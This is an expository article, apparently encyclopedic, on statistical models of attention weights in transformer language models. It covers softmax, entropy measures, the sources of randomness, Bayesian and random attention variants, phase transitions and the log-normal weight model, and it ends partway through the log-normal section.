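# Statistical models of attention weights in transformer language models

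## Scores, softmax and what is random about attention

A transformer is a neural network for sequences, such as the words of a text. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each position in the sequence gathers information from other positions in a step called attention. For each position, the network computes attention weights, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and uses them to average information from the positions it can reach. A statistical model of attention weights describes which distribution these numbers follow, how many positions share most of the weight, and how much the numbers change when the text changes. Researchers use such models to choose a network's starting parameters, to save memory when the network runs, and to explain what parts of a trained network compute.

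### From text to attention weights

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), uses vectors with 512 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector at every position. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each position's vector separately. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the research on attention, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

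The original formulation of attention stacks the results of a layer's heads and multiplies the whole stack by one matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this matrix can be split into one block per head. Running each head alone and adding up the results then gives exactly the same output, so it makes sense to model a single head.

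Before a head in GPT-2 reads the vectors, the model applies LayerNorm to each of them. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, give the exact recipe: subtract the mean of the vector's entries, divide by their standard deviation, then apply a learned scale and offset to each entry. Write $x_i$ for the resulting vector at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three matrices of learned parameters to get a query, a key and a value:

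$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i .$$

Loosely, the query represents what is relevant at position $i$, the key represents what position $i$ has to offer to others, and the value is the content that moves if another position attends to it. The attention score of position $i$ for position $j$ is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$:

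$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

The softmax function turns scores into attention weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, the softmax denominator $Z_i$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{l=1}^{i} e^{s_{il}} .$$

The sum stops at $i$ because a language model must predict the next token without seeing it. A causal mask enforces this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so that their exponentials are zero. The weights $(a_{i1}, \dots, a_{ii})$ form one attention row, and the rows of all positions together form the head's attention pattern on that text. Finally the head averages the values and applies its block of the output matrix:

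$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j=1}^{i} a_{ij} v_j .$$

None of these formulas depends on word order, so if the earlier tokens were shuffled, each would keep its weight. A positional encoding supplies the order. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector before the first layer. Many newer models instead rotate the queries and keys by angles that grow with position, so that the score depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content.

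Two properties of softmax matter for any statistical model of attention weights. First, the ratio of two weights in a row is $a_{ij}/a_{il} = e^{s_{ij}-s_{il}}$, so the weights depend only on differences between scores, and adding the same constant to every score in the row changes nothing. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that software therefore subtracts the largest score before taking exponentials, because the exponential of a large number would overflow. Second, the scale of the scores strongly affects the weights, because the differences are exponentiated.

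That second property is why the scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, and the argument for the division is a small statistical model. Vaswani and colleagues assume that the entries of a query and a key are independent random variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Each product of two entries then also has mean 0 and variance 1, and the dot product, a sum of $d_k$ such products, has variance $d_k$. Their heads use $d_k = 64$, so undivided scores would have a standard deviation of 8, and two tokens whose scores were one standard deviation apart would differ in weight by a factor of $e^8$, about 3,000. After the division, the standard deviation is 1 and the factor is $e$, about 2.7. Trained queries and keys need not meet the independence assumption, so the calculation gives a sensible starting scale but does not describe the scores of a trained model.

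### Measuring the spread of a row

Suppose a position can see four tokens and the head gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which sum to 12.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The score spread $\sigma$, which is the standard deviation of the four scores, is 0.83.

How many tokens does this head attend to? All four get some weight, but "four" is plainly a poor answer. The most common measure is attention entropy, the Shannon entropy of the row:

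$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij} .$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight and $\log n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. Since $\log a_{ij} = s_{ij} - \log Z_i$, one can also write it as

$$H_i = \log Z_i - \sum_j a_{ij} s_{ij},$$

the log of the softmax denominator minus the weighted average score. For the example this is $2.49 - 1.45 = 1.05$ nats after rounding. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives an effective number of tokens: $e^{1.05} \approx 2.9$. A row that split its weight equally over 2.9 tokens, if there were such a thing, would have the same entropy.

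The participation ratio is the sum of squared weights, $Y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}^2$. It equals $1/n$ for $n$ equally weighted tokens, so its inverse is another effective number. In the example, $Y = 0.44$ and $1/Y = 2.3$. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) uses "inverse participation ratio" for the sum of squares itself, as is common in physics, so a small value there means widely spread attention.

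Physicists also multiply all the scores by an inverse temperature $\beta$ before the softmax, and larger values make attention sharper. If $Z(\beta)$ is the softmax denominator at inverse temperature $\beta$, the participation ratio is $Z(2\beta)/Z(\beta)^2$. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) uses this identity to get the concentration of a row from denominators. We can check it on the example, where doubling the scores raises the denominator from 12.11 to 63.99, and $63.99/12.11^2 = 0.44$.

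| Attention row | Entropy (nats) | Effective tokens, $e^H$ | Effective tokens, $1/Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens, equal weights | 1.39 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Scores 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1.05 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| The same scores doubled | 0.51 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One token with half the weight, 1,000 tokens sharing the rest equally | 4.15 | 63 | 4.0 |

The two effective numbers can differ widely. In the last row, the head attends to about 60 tokens by the entropy measure and about 4 by the participation ratio. Neither number is wrong. Squaring makes small weights negligible, so the participation ratio depends mostly on the one heavy token, while entropy also depends on the long tail.

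Rows of that shape are common because many heads put a large weight on the first token regardless of the text. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that 57% of the attention in GPT-2 Small went to the first token of the sentence on average, and over 97% in some heads. Before computing entropy, they excluded that token and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. Doing the same to the last row of the table raises its effective number from 63 to 1,000. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average entropy of 2.61 for LLaMA models without the first token, which corresponds to about 14 equally weighted tokens if the entropy uses natural logarithms. The average is substantially lower when the first token is included. Entropy figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens were included.

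Context length is a further complication, since the maximum entropy grows with it. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum, $\log n$, to get a number between 0 and 1. The four-token example scores 0.76 on this scale. But a head that always spreads its weight evenly over ten tokens scores 1 when the context has ten tokens and only a third when it has 1,000, though its scores on the other measures stay the same. The paper also averages the rows of all heads in a layer before computing the entropy, which is not the same as averaging the heads' entropies. If two heads each put all their weight on a different token, both have zero entropy, but their averaged row has an entropy of $\log 2$.

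All of these measures ignore which token gets which weight. Reverse the example row, so that the last token has 0.61 and the first 0.08, and the entropy and participation ratio stay exactly the same. To compare two rows token by token one can use the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j |a_j - b_j| .$$

This is the share of weight that would have to move to turn one row into the other. It ranges from 0 for identical rows to 1 for rows with no token in common. It is 0.67 between the example row and its reversal, and 0.36 between the example row and four equal weights.

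### What can be random

After training, nothing in the formulas above is random, so the same text always produces the same scores and weights. A chatbot's answers vary from run to run because software draws each new token at random from the model's output probabilities, which happens after the last layer. Each drawn token changes the text that later positions attend to, but the weights for any given text are still fixed.

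Any probabilistic claim about attention weights depends on what we choose to vary and what we hold fixed. There are four usual choices, and each is used to answer a different question.

**The parameters at initialisation.** Before training starts, software fills $W_Q$ and $W_K$ with random numbers, so the scores are random even for a fixed text. In the model of Giorlandino and Goldt, each score follows a normal distribution with mean zero, which makes its exponential log-normal. The scores are not independent. The covariance of two scores is proportional to the similarity of the two query tokens times the similarity of the two key tokens, so similar tokens tend to receive similar scores. Giorlandino and Goldt use the model to predict whether a deep network will train at all from a given starting scale. They started 60-layer models from scales that are bad according to their theory, and these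 models failed to train on a collection of short stories. Treating the matrices as random is less useful for studying trained heads, whose matrices are no longer random draws.

**The tokens of the context.** One can instead fix the parameters and the query and draw the other tokens from a distribution. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2025) does this to study what a head outputs when its context is long. If the tokens are drawn independently, the output converges as the context grows, and if they also follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the limit is a linear function of the query. Independence is an unrealistic assumption for real text, where words depend heavily on one another. Running a trained model on thousands of sampled sentences also fixes the parameters and varies the text, but it does not require this assumption.

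**The query.** A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and for long texts this store can outgrow the memory of the hardware. Which tokens could it discard? That depends on queries that do not exist yet. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, therefore hold the stored keys fixed and model future queries as normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. (Their "attention scores" are the weights after the softmax.) The expected exponentiated score of a key $k$ then has a closed form:

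$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{q \cdot k/\sqrt{d_k}}\right] = \exp\!\left(\frac{\mu \cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \frac{k^\top \Sigma k}{2 d_k}\right).$$

The first term is the key's average score and the second is half the variance of its score. Take two tokens with an average score of 0, one whose score never changes and one whose score has a variance of 2. The formula gives them 1 and $e$. The variable token gets the larger value because the exponential rises far more for its occasional high scores than it falls for the low ones. Devoto and colleagues divide these expectations by their sum to estimate each token's future weight. The estimate is approximate because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages, but it ranks tokens well enough to be useful. On Ruler, a benchmark of long-text tasks, discarding half of the stored tokens in texts of about 4,000 tokens lowered the model Qwen3-8B's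 result from 95.3 to 94.7, and discarding 90% lowered it to 65.4.

**An imagined draw of one token.** A row of attention weights is non-negative and sums to one, so it can be treated as the probabilities for drawing one token at random. The model computes the weighted average of the values exactly, without drawing a token, but the imagined draw gives the measures above a concrete meaning. Entropy measures how unpredictable the drawn token would be. The participation ratio is the probability that two independent draws pick the same token, and the weighted average of the values is the expectation of the drawn token's value vector. In this reading, the weights are fixed and only the identity of the token is random.

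The lottery also connects softmax to the theory of choice. *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) derives softmax attention as the simplest choice rule compatible with Luce's axiom, under which the odds between two options do not depend on the other options available. In the example, the odds of the first token against the second are $e$ to 1. Adding a fifth token with a score of 0 lowers their weights to 0.56 and 0.21 but does not change these odds.

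### Spread within a row and variation across texts

"This head's attention varies a lot" can mean two things: that weight is spread over many tokens within one row, or that the weight on one particular position changes from text to text. Entropy measures the spread within a row for a fixed text. Comparing $a_{ij}$ over many texts, with positions $i$ and $j$ fixed, measures the change between texts.

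In this example, two heads process four texts of four tokens each, and we consider only the attention row for the last position. Head A gives every token a weight of 0.25 in every text, so its entropy is 1.39 nats, the maximum, and its variation across texts is zero. Head B puts all its weight on the first token in the first text, the second token in the second text, and so on. Its entropy is zero in every text, but the total variation distance between its rows for any two texts is 1, the maximum.

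Averaging each head's row over the four texts gives 0.25 at every position for both heads. A plot of average attention, though a natural choice, therefore looks the same for a head that attends equally to every token and a head that attends to exactly one token each time. To distinguish them, one has to compute the entropy of each row before averaging, or measure how far individual rows lie from the average row. That distance is 0 for head A and 0.75 for head B.

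Vig and Belinkov used a measure of this second kind on GPT-2 Small. Their attention variability sums the absolute differences between each weight and its average over texts, then divides by twice the total weight. If each row summed to one, this would be the average total variation distance from the head's mean row, but their rows sum to less than one because they drop the first token. They read a high value as a sign that a head responds to content, and a low value as a sign that it responds to position.

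A head's attention weights can vary little from text to text whether they are concentrated on a few tokens or spread over many. Head 11 in layer 4 attends mainly to the previous token, and its variability is just 0.004. A head in layer 0 spreads its weight roughly evenly over all the earlier tokens, and Vig and Belinkov class it as position-based too. For both heads, one could predict most of the row without reading the text.

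## Attention weights as probabilities, random draws and learned parameters

An attention row has the form of a probability distribution, but that doesn't determine what the probabilities refer to or whether anything is random. Some researchers treat the weights as probabilities of a hidden choice of token. Others make the weights themselves random, replace them with a table of numbers that doesn't depend on the text, or study which patterns training is likely to produce. Researchers can build networks based on several of these ideas and compare them with an ordinary transformer.

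### A hidden choice of token

The imagined draw of one token becomes a full model once we say how the data arise. In *Probabilistic Attention for Interactive Segmentation* (2021), the story starts with a hidden choice of one stored item, where item $j$ has prior probability $\pi_j$. The chosen item then produces a query and a value, each with normally distributed noise. Suppose the query scatters around the key $k_j$ with variance $\sqrt{d_k}$ in every entry. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a query $q$ came from item $j$:

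$$P(j \mid q) \;\propto\; \pi_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{|q-k_j|^2}{2\sqrt{d_k}}\right) \;\propto\; \pi_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{|k_j|^2}{2\sqrt{d_k}}\right) \exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

The last factor is the exponentiated attention score, so these probabilities equal the attention weights if the other two factors cancel. They cancel when all keys have the same length and the prior is uniform, or when the prior favours long keys by exactly the right amount. With $d_k = 64$, for example, a key of squared length 80 would need a prior $e$ times as large as that of a key of squared length 64.

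Under these assumptions, the head's output before the output matrix is the expectation of the value vector given the query. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, sets out when this holds and notes that such a posterior mean is the best estimate only under squared error.

*Attention* (2023) observes that the posterior of any hidden discrete variable is a softmax of log joint probabilities. One can therefore describe every attention row as a posterior over something, and no measurement of the weights alone could refute that description. The algebra does not support the much stronger claim that a trained head's queries scatter around its keys.

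### Softmax as a compromise between score and entropy

Softmax is also the solution to an optimisation problem. Consider every way $p$ of spreading one unit of weight over the tokens a position can see. The attention row is the one that maximises the expected score plus the entropy:

$$a = \arg\max_p \Big\{ \sum_j p_j s_j + H(p) \Big\}.$$

The proof takes one line. Since $s_j = \log a_j + \log Z$, we can rewrite the quantity in braces as

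$$\log Z - \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{a_j}.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $p$ from $a$, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only when $p = a$, so the maximum is $\log Z$, and only the attention row reaches it. Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, proves the same result with Lagrange multipliers.

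For the scores 2, 1, 0 and 0 from the previous section, putting all the weight on the first token gives an expected score of 2 and zero entropy, for a total of 2. Equal weights give an expected score of 0.75 and an entropy of 1.39, for a total of 2.14. The attention row has a lower expected score than the first option and less entropy than the second, but its total is higher than both at 2.49, the log of the softmax denominator.

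*You Need Better Attention Priors* (2026) describes the entropy term as a penalty for moving away from equal weights. If we instead penalise distance from some other distribution $\pi$, the attention weights become proportional to $\pi_j e^{s_j}$, which is the Bayesian formula with $\pi$ as the prior.

This does not explain why transformers use softmax unless one already has a reason to prefer entropy. Litman shows that other penalties lead to other functions. If we subtract half the sum of the squared weights instead of adding the entropy, we get sparsemax, which sets $p_j = \max(0, s_j - t)$ and picks the threshold $t$ so that the weights sum to one. For the example scores, $t = 1$ and the first token gets all the weight. The entropy formula also holds equally for trained and untrained heads, so it does not show what a head has learned.

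Litman's result about training is more informative. Let $u_j$ be the rate at which extra weight on token $j$ would lower the training loss. Gradient descent then changes the score of token $j$ in proportion to

$$a_j \Big( u_j - \sum_l a_l u_l \Big).$$

Training raises a token's score if the token is more useful than the current weighted average. Reinforcement learning uses the same rule for a system that draws one action at random and compares its reward with the average. Attention gives the exact expected update without a random draw.

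### Averaging before or after the next step

The obvious objection to the hidden-choice reading is that a transformer never makes a random draw. It averages the value vectors and passes the average on. If there were a real hidden choice, the model would pass on one value vector, and any averaging would come at the end, over the possible results.

Averaging before the next step can give a different result from averaging after it, even with only two tokens. If each token has a weight of 0.5 and their values are 1 and −1, the head outputs 0. A next step that replaces negative numbers with zero, as many feed-forward networks do, also gives 0. If one token is drawn at random instead, that step gives 1 half the time and 0 half the time, which averages to 0.5. With a linear step such as $3v + 2$, both orders give 2.

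In a transformer, multiplying by the output matrix and adding the result to the token's vector are both linear. The expected-value reading is therefore exact up to that point, but can fail at the next LayerNorm or feed-forward network. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2018) bounds the error. Averaging over tokens before computing an output's probability, rather than after, changes the result by at most the maximum curvature of the function that maps the choice of token to that probability. The error is zero when one token has all the weight.

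Averaging first can also lose information. A row that puts all its weight on a third token with value 0 gives the same output as the row above, so later layers cannot distinguish an even chance of 1 or −1 from a certain 0. The output can be the best squared-error estimate of a value without being sufficient for predicting the next token. Chedid separates this kind of loss from errors made by the network that reads the head's output.

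### Attention that really is random

Deng and colleagues built and trained the hidden-choice version in recurrent translation networks, the predecessors of transformers. In these networks, each new word of the translation attends once to the source sentence. The exact method predicts the next word separately from each source word and averages the predictions using the attention weights. This takes a lot of computation because the prediction step runs once per source word.

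Their cheaper method, variational attention, draws a single source word during training. Write $f_j$ for the probability of the correct next word if the hidden choice is source word $j$. The training objective is the right-hand side of

$$\log \sum_j a_j f_j \;\ge\; \sum_j q_j \log f_j - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, a),$$

where $q$ is a second distribution over source words. A helper network produces $q$, and unlike the attention row it can use the correct translation. The inequality is the softmax formula in another guise, with $\log f_j$ as the score and $a$ in place of equal weights. The two sides are equal when $q_j$ is proportional to $a_j f_j$.

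Suppose two source words each have a weight of 0.5, and the correct word has probability 0.9 given the first and 0.1 given the second. The true log-probability of the correct word is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. An older method, hard attention, sets $q = a = (0.5, 0.5)$, which gives a lower bound of −1.20. Setting $q = (0.9, 0.1)$ makes the bound exact, at −0.69.

The table has the results for German-to-English translation. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the correct word, so lower is better. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and higher is better.

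| Training method | Perplexity | BLEU | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 7.17 | 32.77 | 1.24 |
| Hidden choice, exact | 6.34 | 33.29 | 0.82 |
| Hard attention, all source words | 7.37 | 31.40 | 0.05 |
| Variational attention, all source words | 6.08 | 33.68 | 0.54 |
| Variational attention, one draw | 6.17 | 33.30 | 0.52 |

The order of averaging mattered in practice, though the gain in translation quality was modest. On questions about images, the exact method raised the accuracy score from 58.93 to 60.33, but variational attention lowered it slightly.

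In another experiment, Deng and colleagues trained a translation network with ordinary attention, then tested it as a hidden-choice model using only its most heavily weighted source words. Its performance fell only slightly. A network trained as a hidden-choice model did badly when tested with ordinary attention. Ordinary attention in these networks thus seems to approximate a hidden choice. I would not extend this conclusion to transformers without new evidence, since they estimate that the best translation transformers of the time used the equivalent of 150 attention queries per word. An exact calculation would have to sum over all combinations of 150 choices.

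In variational attention as tabulated above, the choice of token is random but the weights are not. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Attention Modules*, make the weights random too. For each token, they draw a positive number from a Weibull or log-normal distribution whose mean is the exponentiated score, then divide each number by the sum of all of them. The log-normal version is equivalent to adding normal noise to every score before the softmax. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the token with the lower score gets the larger weight in about 24% of draws.

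The training objective again has two parts. It is the expected log-probability of the correct answer minus the KL divergence between the distribution of the drawn numbers and a prior. A small network computes the prior from the keys alone, so the prior represents how important each token is before the query is known. Because the noise enters through a fixed formula, ordinary gradient descent can train the whole system. For a single prediction, Fan and colleagues replace the random numbers with their means, which gives ordinary softmax. Repeated draws give an estimate of the network's uncertainty.

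On the same translation benchmark, the Weibull version reached a BLEU score of 33.81. On image questions, it barely changed accuracy, from 66.95% to 67.02%, but when the images were noisy it raised accuracy from 61.25% to 62.89%. The method therefore seems most useful where the input is unreliable. Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned ALBERT, a pretrained language model, with random attention. Its score rose from 86.5 to 88.5 on a paraphrase test and from 92.4 to 92.7 on a sentiment test.

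Standard transformers still compute their attention weights without sampling. In later work, *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (Alswaidan and Varner, 2026) adds noise to the query-like state instead of the weights. The procedure repeatedly moves this state vector towards the softmax-weighted average of stored patterns and adds normal noise at each step. The attention weights are fixed for any given state. The procedure needs no training, and it generates new images and protein sequences from small collections.

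### Patterns that ignore the text

Attention weights can also come from a table of numbers instead of queries and keys. *Synthesizer* (Tay, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) gives each head a table with one entry for every pair of positions and applies softmax to each row. Training adjusts the entries from random starting values, and the trained table is the same for every text. In a second version, the entries stay at their random starting values.

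On English-to-German translation, the ordinary transformer scored 27.67 BLEU, the trained table 27.27 and the frozen table 23.89. On language modelling, their perplexities were 38.21, 40.60 and 50.52 respectively (lower is better). A learned fixed pattern therefore recovered most of the ordinary transformer's performance, and more than an arbitrary one did. The trained table fell further behind the ordinary transformer on summarisation but outperformed it on dialogue.

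Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) ran a sharper test with two kinds of randomness in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (earlier titled *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*). In Frozen-QK, the query and key matrices keep their random starting values, but the scores still depend on the text. In MixiT, the attention pattern is a frozen random matrix that does not depend on the text. Its rows sum to one, but it has no softmax and its entries can be negative, so they are not strictly attention weights. The rest of each network, including the feed-forward networks, is trained as usual.

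| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Retrieving a value by its key | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Following repeated pairs over several steps | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Log perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |

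MixiT does well when the useful positions are the same in every input, as in addition, or when a rough mixture of all the words is enough, as in sentiment. It fails when the relevant position depends on the content of the text. In the retrieval task, the input contains up to 30 key–value pairs, and the model must return the value for one key. Picking one of the values in the input at random would score about 13%, so MixiT has essentially not learned the task.

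Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", this leads the model to predict "B". Unlike MixiT, Frozen-QK can form these heads even though its query and key matrices never change, because training can change the vectors that those matrices multiply.

When the networks were trained to memorise random pairs, the standard network stored 2.98 bits per trainable parameter, Frozen-QK 2.25 and MixiT 2.18. A network with trainable attention but frozen feed-forward parameters stored 1.13. Memorisation therefore depends more on the feed-forward networks, although trained attention helps.

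On language, MixiT's log perplexity is 0.95 higher than the standard transformer's, which makes its perplexity about 2.6 times as high. Dong and colleagues call this result surprisingly close, which seems generous. Frozen-QK's perplexity is 1.3 times the standard transformer's. These networks also adapted to their frozen patterns from the start of training, which is easier than having an already trained model's patterns replaced by their average.

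### A posterior distribution over patterns

Probabilities can also come from training. When a model's parameters are drawn at random and then trained on a set of examples, some attention patterns are more likely to result than others. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) calculates these probabilities for a head that learns to copy the previous token, the first half of an induction head.

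Their network has one layer and one head. Each training sequence contains 25 tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary of 5, and the correct output at each position is the token before it. The first position wraps around to the last, and there is no causal mask. The parameters have a normal prior distribution. Averaging over all parameters that produce the same attention pattern $G$ leaves a posterior distribution over patterns:

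$$p(G \mid \text{data}) \propto e^{-S(G)} .$$

Physicists call $S$ the action. One of its two terms is larger for patterns that are improbable under the prior, and the other is larger for patterns that fit the training examples badly. The most probable pattern has the lowest $S$.

An attention pattern has $25 \times 25$ entries, but the symmetry of the task leaves only two components that matter, attending equally to all tokens and attending only to the previous one. Softmax attention weights sum to one, so a single number $m$ fixes the mixture. With $L$ tokens, every token gets $(1-m)/L$ and the previous token gets an extra $m$. Lavie and colleagues use $m$, up to a scale factor, as their order parameter, a number that distinguishes one regime from another. For $L = 25$, every token has a weight of 0.04 at $m = 0$, while at $m = 0.5$ the previous token has 0.52 and the others have 0.02 each.

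To produce a given $m$, the score of the previous token must exceed the others by

$$\log \frac{1+(L-1)m}{1-m},$$

which is 3.3 for $m = 0.5$. The prior charges for the square of this gap, while the benefit of copying grows with the number of training sequences. With few sequences, the action is lowest near $m = 0$. As the number grows, a second low point forms at a large $m$, with a barrier in between. Near 300 sequences the two are equally deep, and beyond that the copying pattern wins. The most probable $m$ therefore jumps, which makes this a first-order phase transition.

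The jump is sharp because the action is multiplied by a large factor, $30 \times 25 = 750$ in the experiments. If the actions of two patterns differ by 0.01 before this multiplication, one pattern is about $e^{7.5}$, or 1,800, times as probable as the other.

Linear attention behaves differently. It omits the softmax and divides the scores by $L$, so its weights need not sum to one. With all scores at zero, a softmax head already averages the whole context, but a linear head outputs nothing. It has to learn to average before it can learn to copy. Let $c$ be the strength of equal attention. For small $c$, the action has roughly the form

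$$\frac{r}{2}c^2 + \frac{u}{4}c^4, \qquad u > 0,$$

where $r$ falls as the training set grows. While $r$ is positive, the minimum is at $c = 0$. Once $r$ is negative, it moves to $\pm\sqrt{-r/u}$, which starts from zero and grows without a jump. This is a continuous, or second-order, transition.

The point at which the transition happens is somewhat ambiguous. Lavie and colleagues' formula places the loss of stability at about 23 training sequences, but they describe the transition in their experiments as occurring near 100. At 100, the trained networks clearly attend equally to all tokens. Copying then takes over gradually, around a predicted scale of 322 sequences, with no second transition.

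To test the theory, Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 training-set sizes, from 1 to 800 sequences. They first used Adam, a standard optimiser, and then a noisy form of gradient descent that samples from the posterior if it runs for long enough. For softmax attention, the measured order parameter matched the prediction, and the loss fell abruptly near 300 sequences. The match was also close for linear attention, but some Adam runs got stuck in worse solutions. The Adam results exclude those runs, which were identified by their loss rather than their attention patterns.

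Lavie and colleagues present the result as an explanation for why copying appears abruptly in language models, and argue that softmax attention may show no sign of the change beforehand. However, the theory compares networks at the end of training on different amounts of data, whereas researchers saw induction heads appear abruptly in language models during a single training run. The theory also assumes independent tokens and a very wide network, and it leaves out the second layer that would turn copying into a working induction head.

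## The log-normal model of attention weights

The score spread σ is often enough to roughly describe a long attention row. If the scores look like independent draws from a normal distribution, the weights are approximately log-normal, meaning their logarithms are normally distributed. The row's entropy and the share of weight on its top tokens then depend only on σ and the number of tokens $n$. Unlike the posterior over attention patterns, this model requires no particular task or training set, but it doesn't predict which tokens get the weight.

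### From normal scores to log-normal weights

An attention score is a sum of $d_k$ products of corresponding query and key entries, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many comparable, weakly related terms is approximately normal. Nahshan, Kampeas and Haleva (2023), in *Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration*, assume that the entries of queries and keys are normal with mean zero and variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_k^2$. The scaled sum then has variance $\sigma^2 = \sigma_q^2\sigma_k^2$ if queries and keys are independent, with an additional covariance term if they are not.

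Each row has a single, fixed query $q$, so if the key entries are independent and normal, the row's scores are exactly normal with variance $\sigma_k^2|q|^2/d_k$. Doubling $|q|$ therefore doubles the row's σ, so the model works best when applied to one row at a time.

The rest of the derivation needs only one identity. Write $\varphi(x;\mu,\sigma^2)$ for the normal density with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Completing the square in the exponent gives

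$$e^{x}\,\varphi(x;\mu,\sigma^2) = e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}\,\varphi(x;\mu+\sigma^2,\sigma^2).$$

In words, multiplying a normal density by $e^x$ produces another normal density of the same width, shifted up by $\sigma^2$ and multiplied by a constant. That constant, $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$, is the average exponentiated score. The softmax denominator is a sum of $n$ exponentiated scores, so in a long row

$$Z \approx n\,e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}.$$

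The standard deviation of $Z$, as a fraction of its mean, is $\sqrt{(e^{\sigma^2}-1)/n}$. For 1,024 tokens this is 4% when $\sigma = 1$ and 23% when $\sigma = 2$. A change of 23% in the denominator shifts every log weight in the row by about 0.2, which is small compared with a spread of 2 between tokens. If we treat $Z$ as constant, then $\log a_j = s_j - \log Z$ is just a shifted score:

$$\log a_j \;\sim\; \mathcal N\!\left(-\log n - \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2},\; \sigma^2\right).$$

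The term $-\sigma^2/2$ keeps the average weight at $1/n$. A log-normal variable has a mean above its median, so the median weight is below $1/n$. With $\sigma = 2$, the median weight is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of $1/n$, and only about 16% of tokens have a weight above $1/n$.

Nahshan and colleagues state this result for "moderate" variances and large $n$. For the denominator, they use Leslie Fenton's 1960 approximation, which replaces a sum of log-normal variables with a single one. The approximation matched their measurements for $\sigma^2$ between 0.2 and 1.2. The mean and variance of the attention weights they measured for inputs of different variances also closely matched the theory. This confirms the algebra for suitable inputs but doesn't show that trained heads receive such inputs.

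The case $\sigma = 2$ lies outside the range of their check on Fenton's approximation, since $\sigma^2 = 4$. A more useful condition is that $e^{\sigma^2}$ is much smaller than $n$. Training can push a head past this limit. When Nahshan and colleagues trained a small RoBERTa model, a text encoder, with one head per layer, $\sigma$ rose during training and the entropy of the middle layers fell to about zero. In rows with entropy this low, a few tokens dominate the denominator, so it can't be treated as constant.

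### Entropy and the share of the top tokens

Attention entropy is the log of the softmax denominator minus the weighted average score. According to the identity, weighting each score by its exponential shifts the distribution up by $\sigma^2$, so the weighted average score is $\mu+\sigma^2$. Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025), in *Scale-invariant attention*, derive the same average by direct integration. The entropy is therefore

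$$H \approx \left(\log n + \mu + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\right) - \left(\mu + \sigma^2\right) = \log n - \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The mean score cancels because the attention weights depend only on differences between scores. The effective number of tokens is $n e^{-\sigma^2/2}$, a fixed fraction of the context for a given σ.

The share of weight on the top tokens follows from the same shift. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A fraction $r$ of the scores lies above the threshold $t = \mu - \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(r)$. Weighted by their exponentials, the scores have mean $\mu+\sigma^2$ instead of $\mu$, so the share of the weight above that threshold is

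$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu+\sigma^2-t}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\sigma + \Phi^{-1}(r)\right).$$

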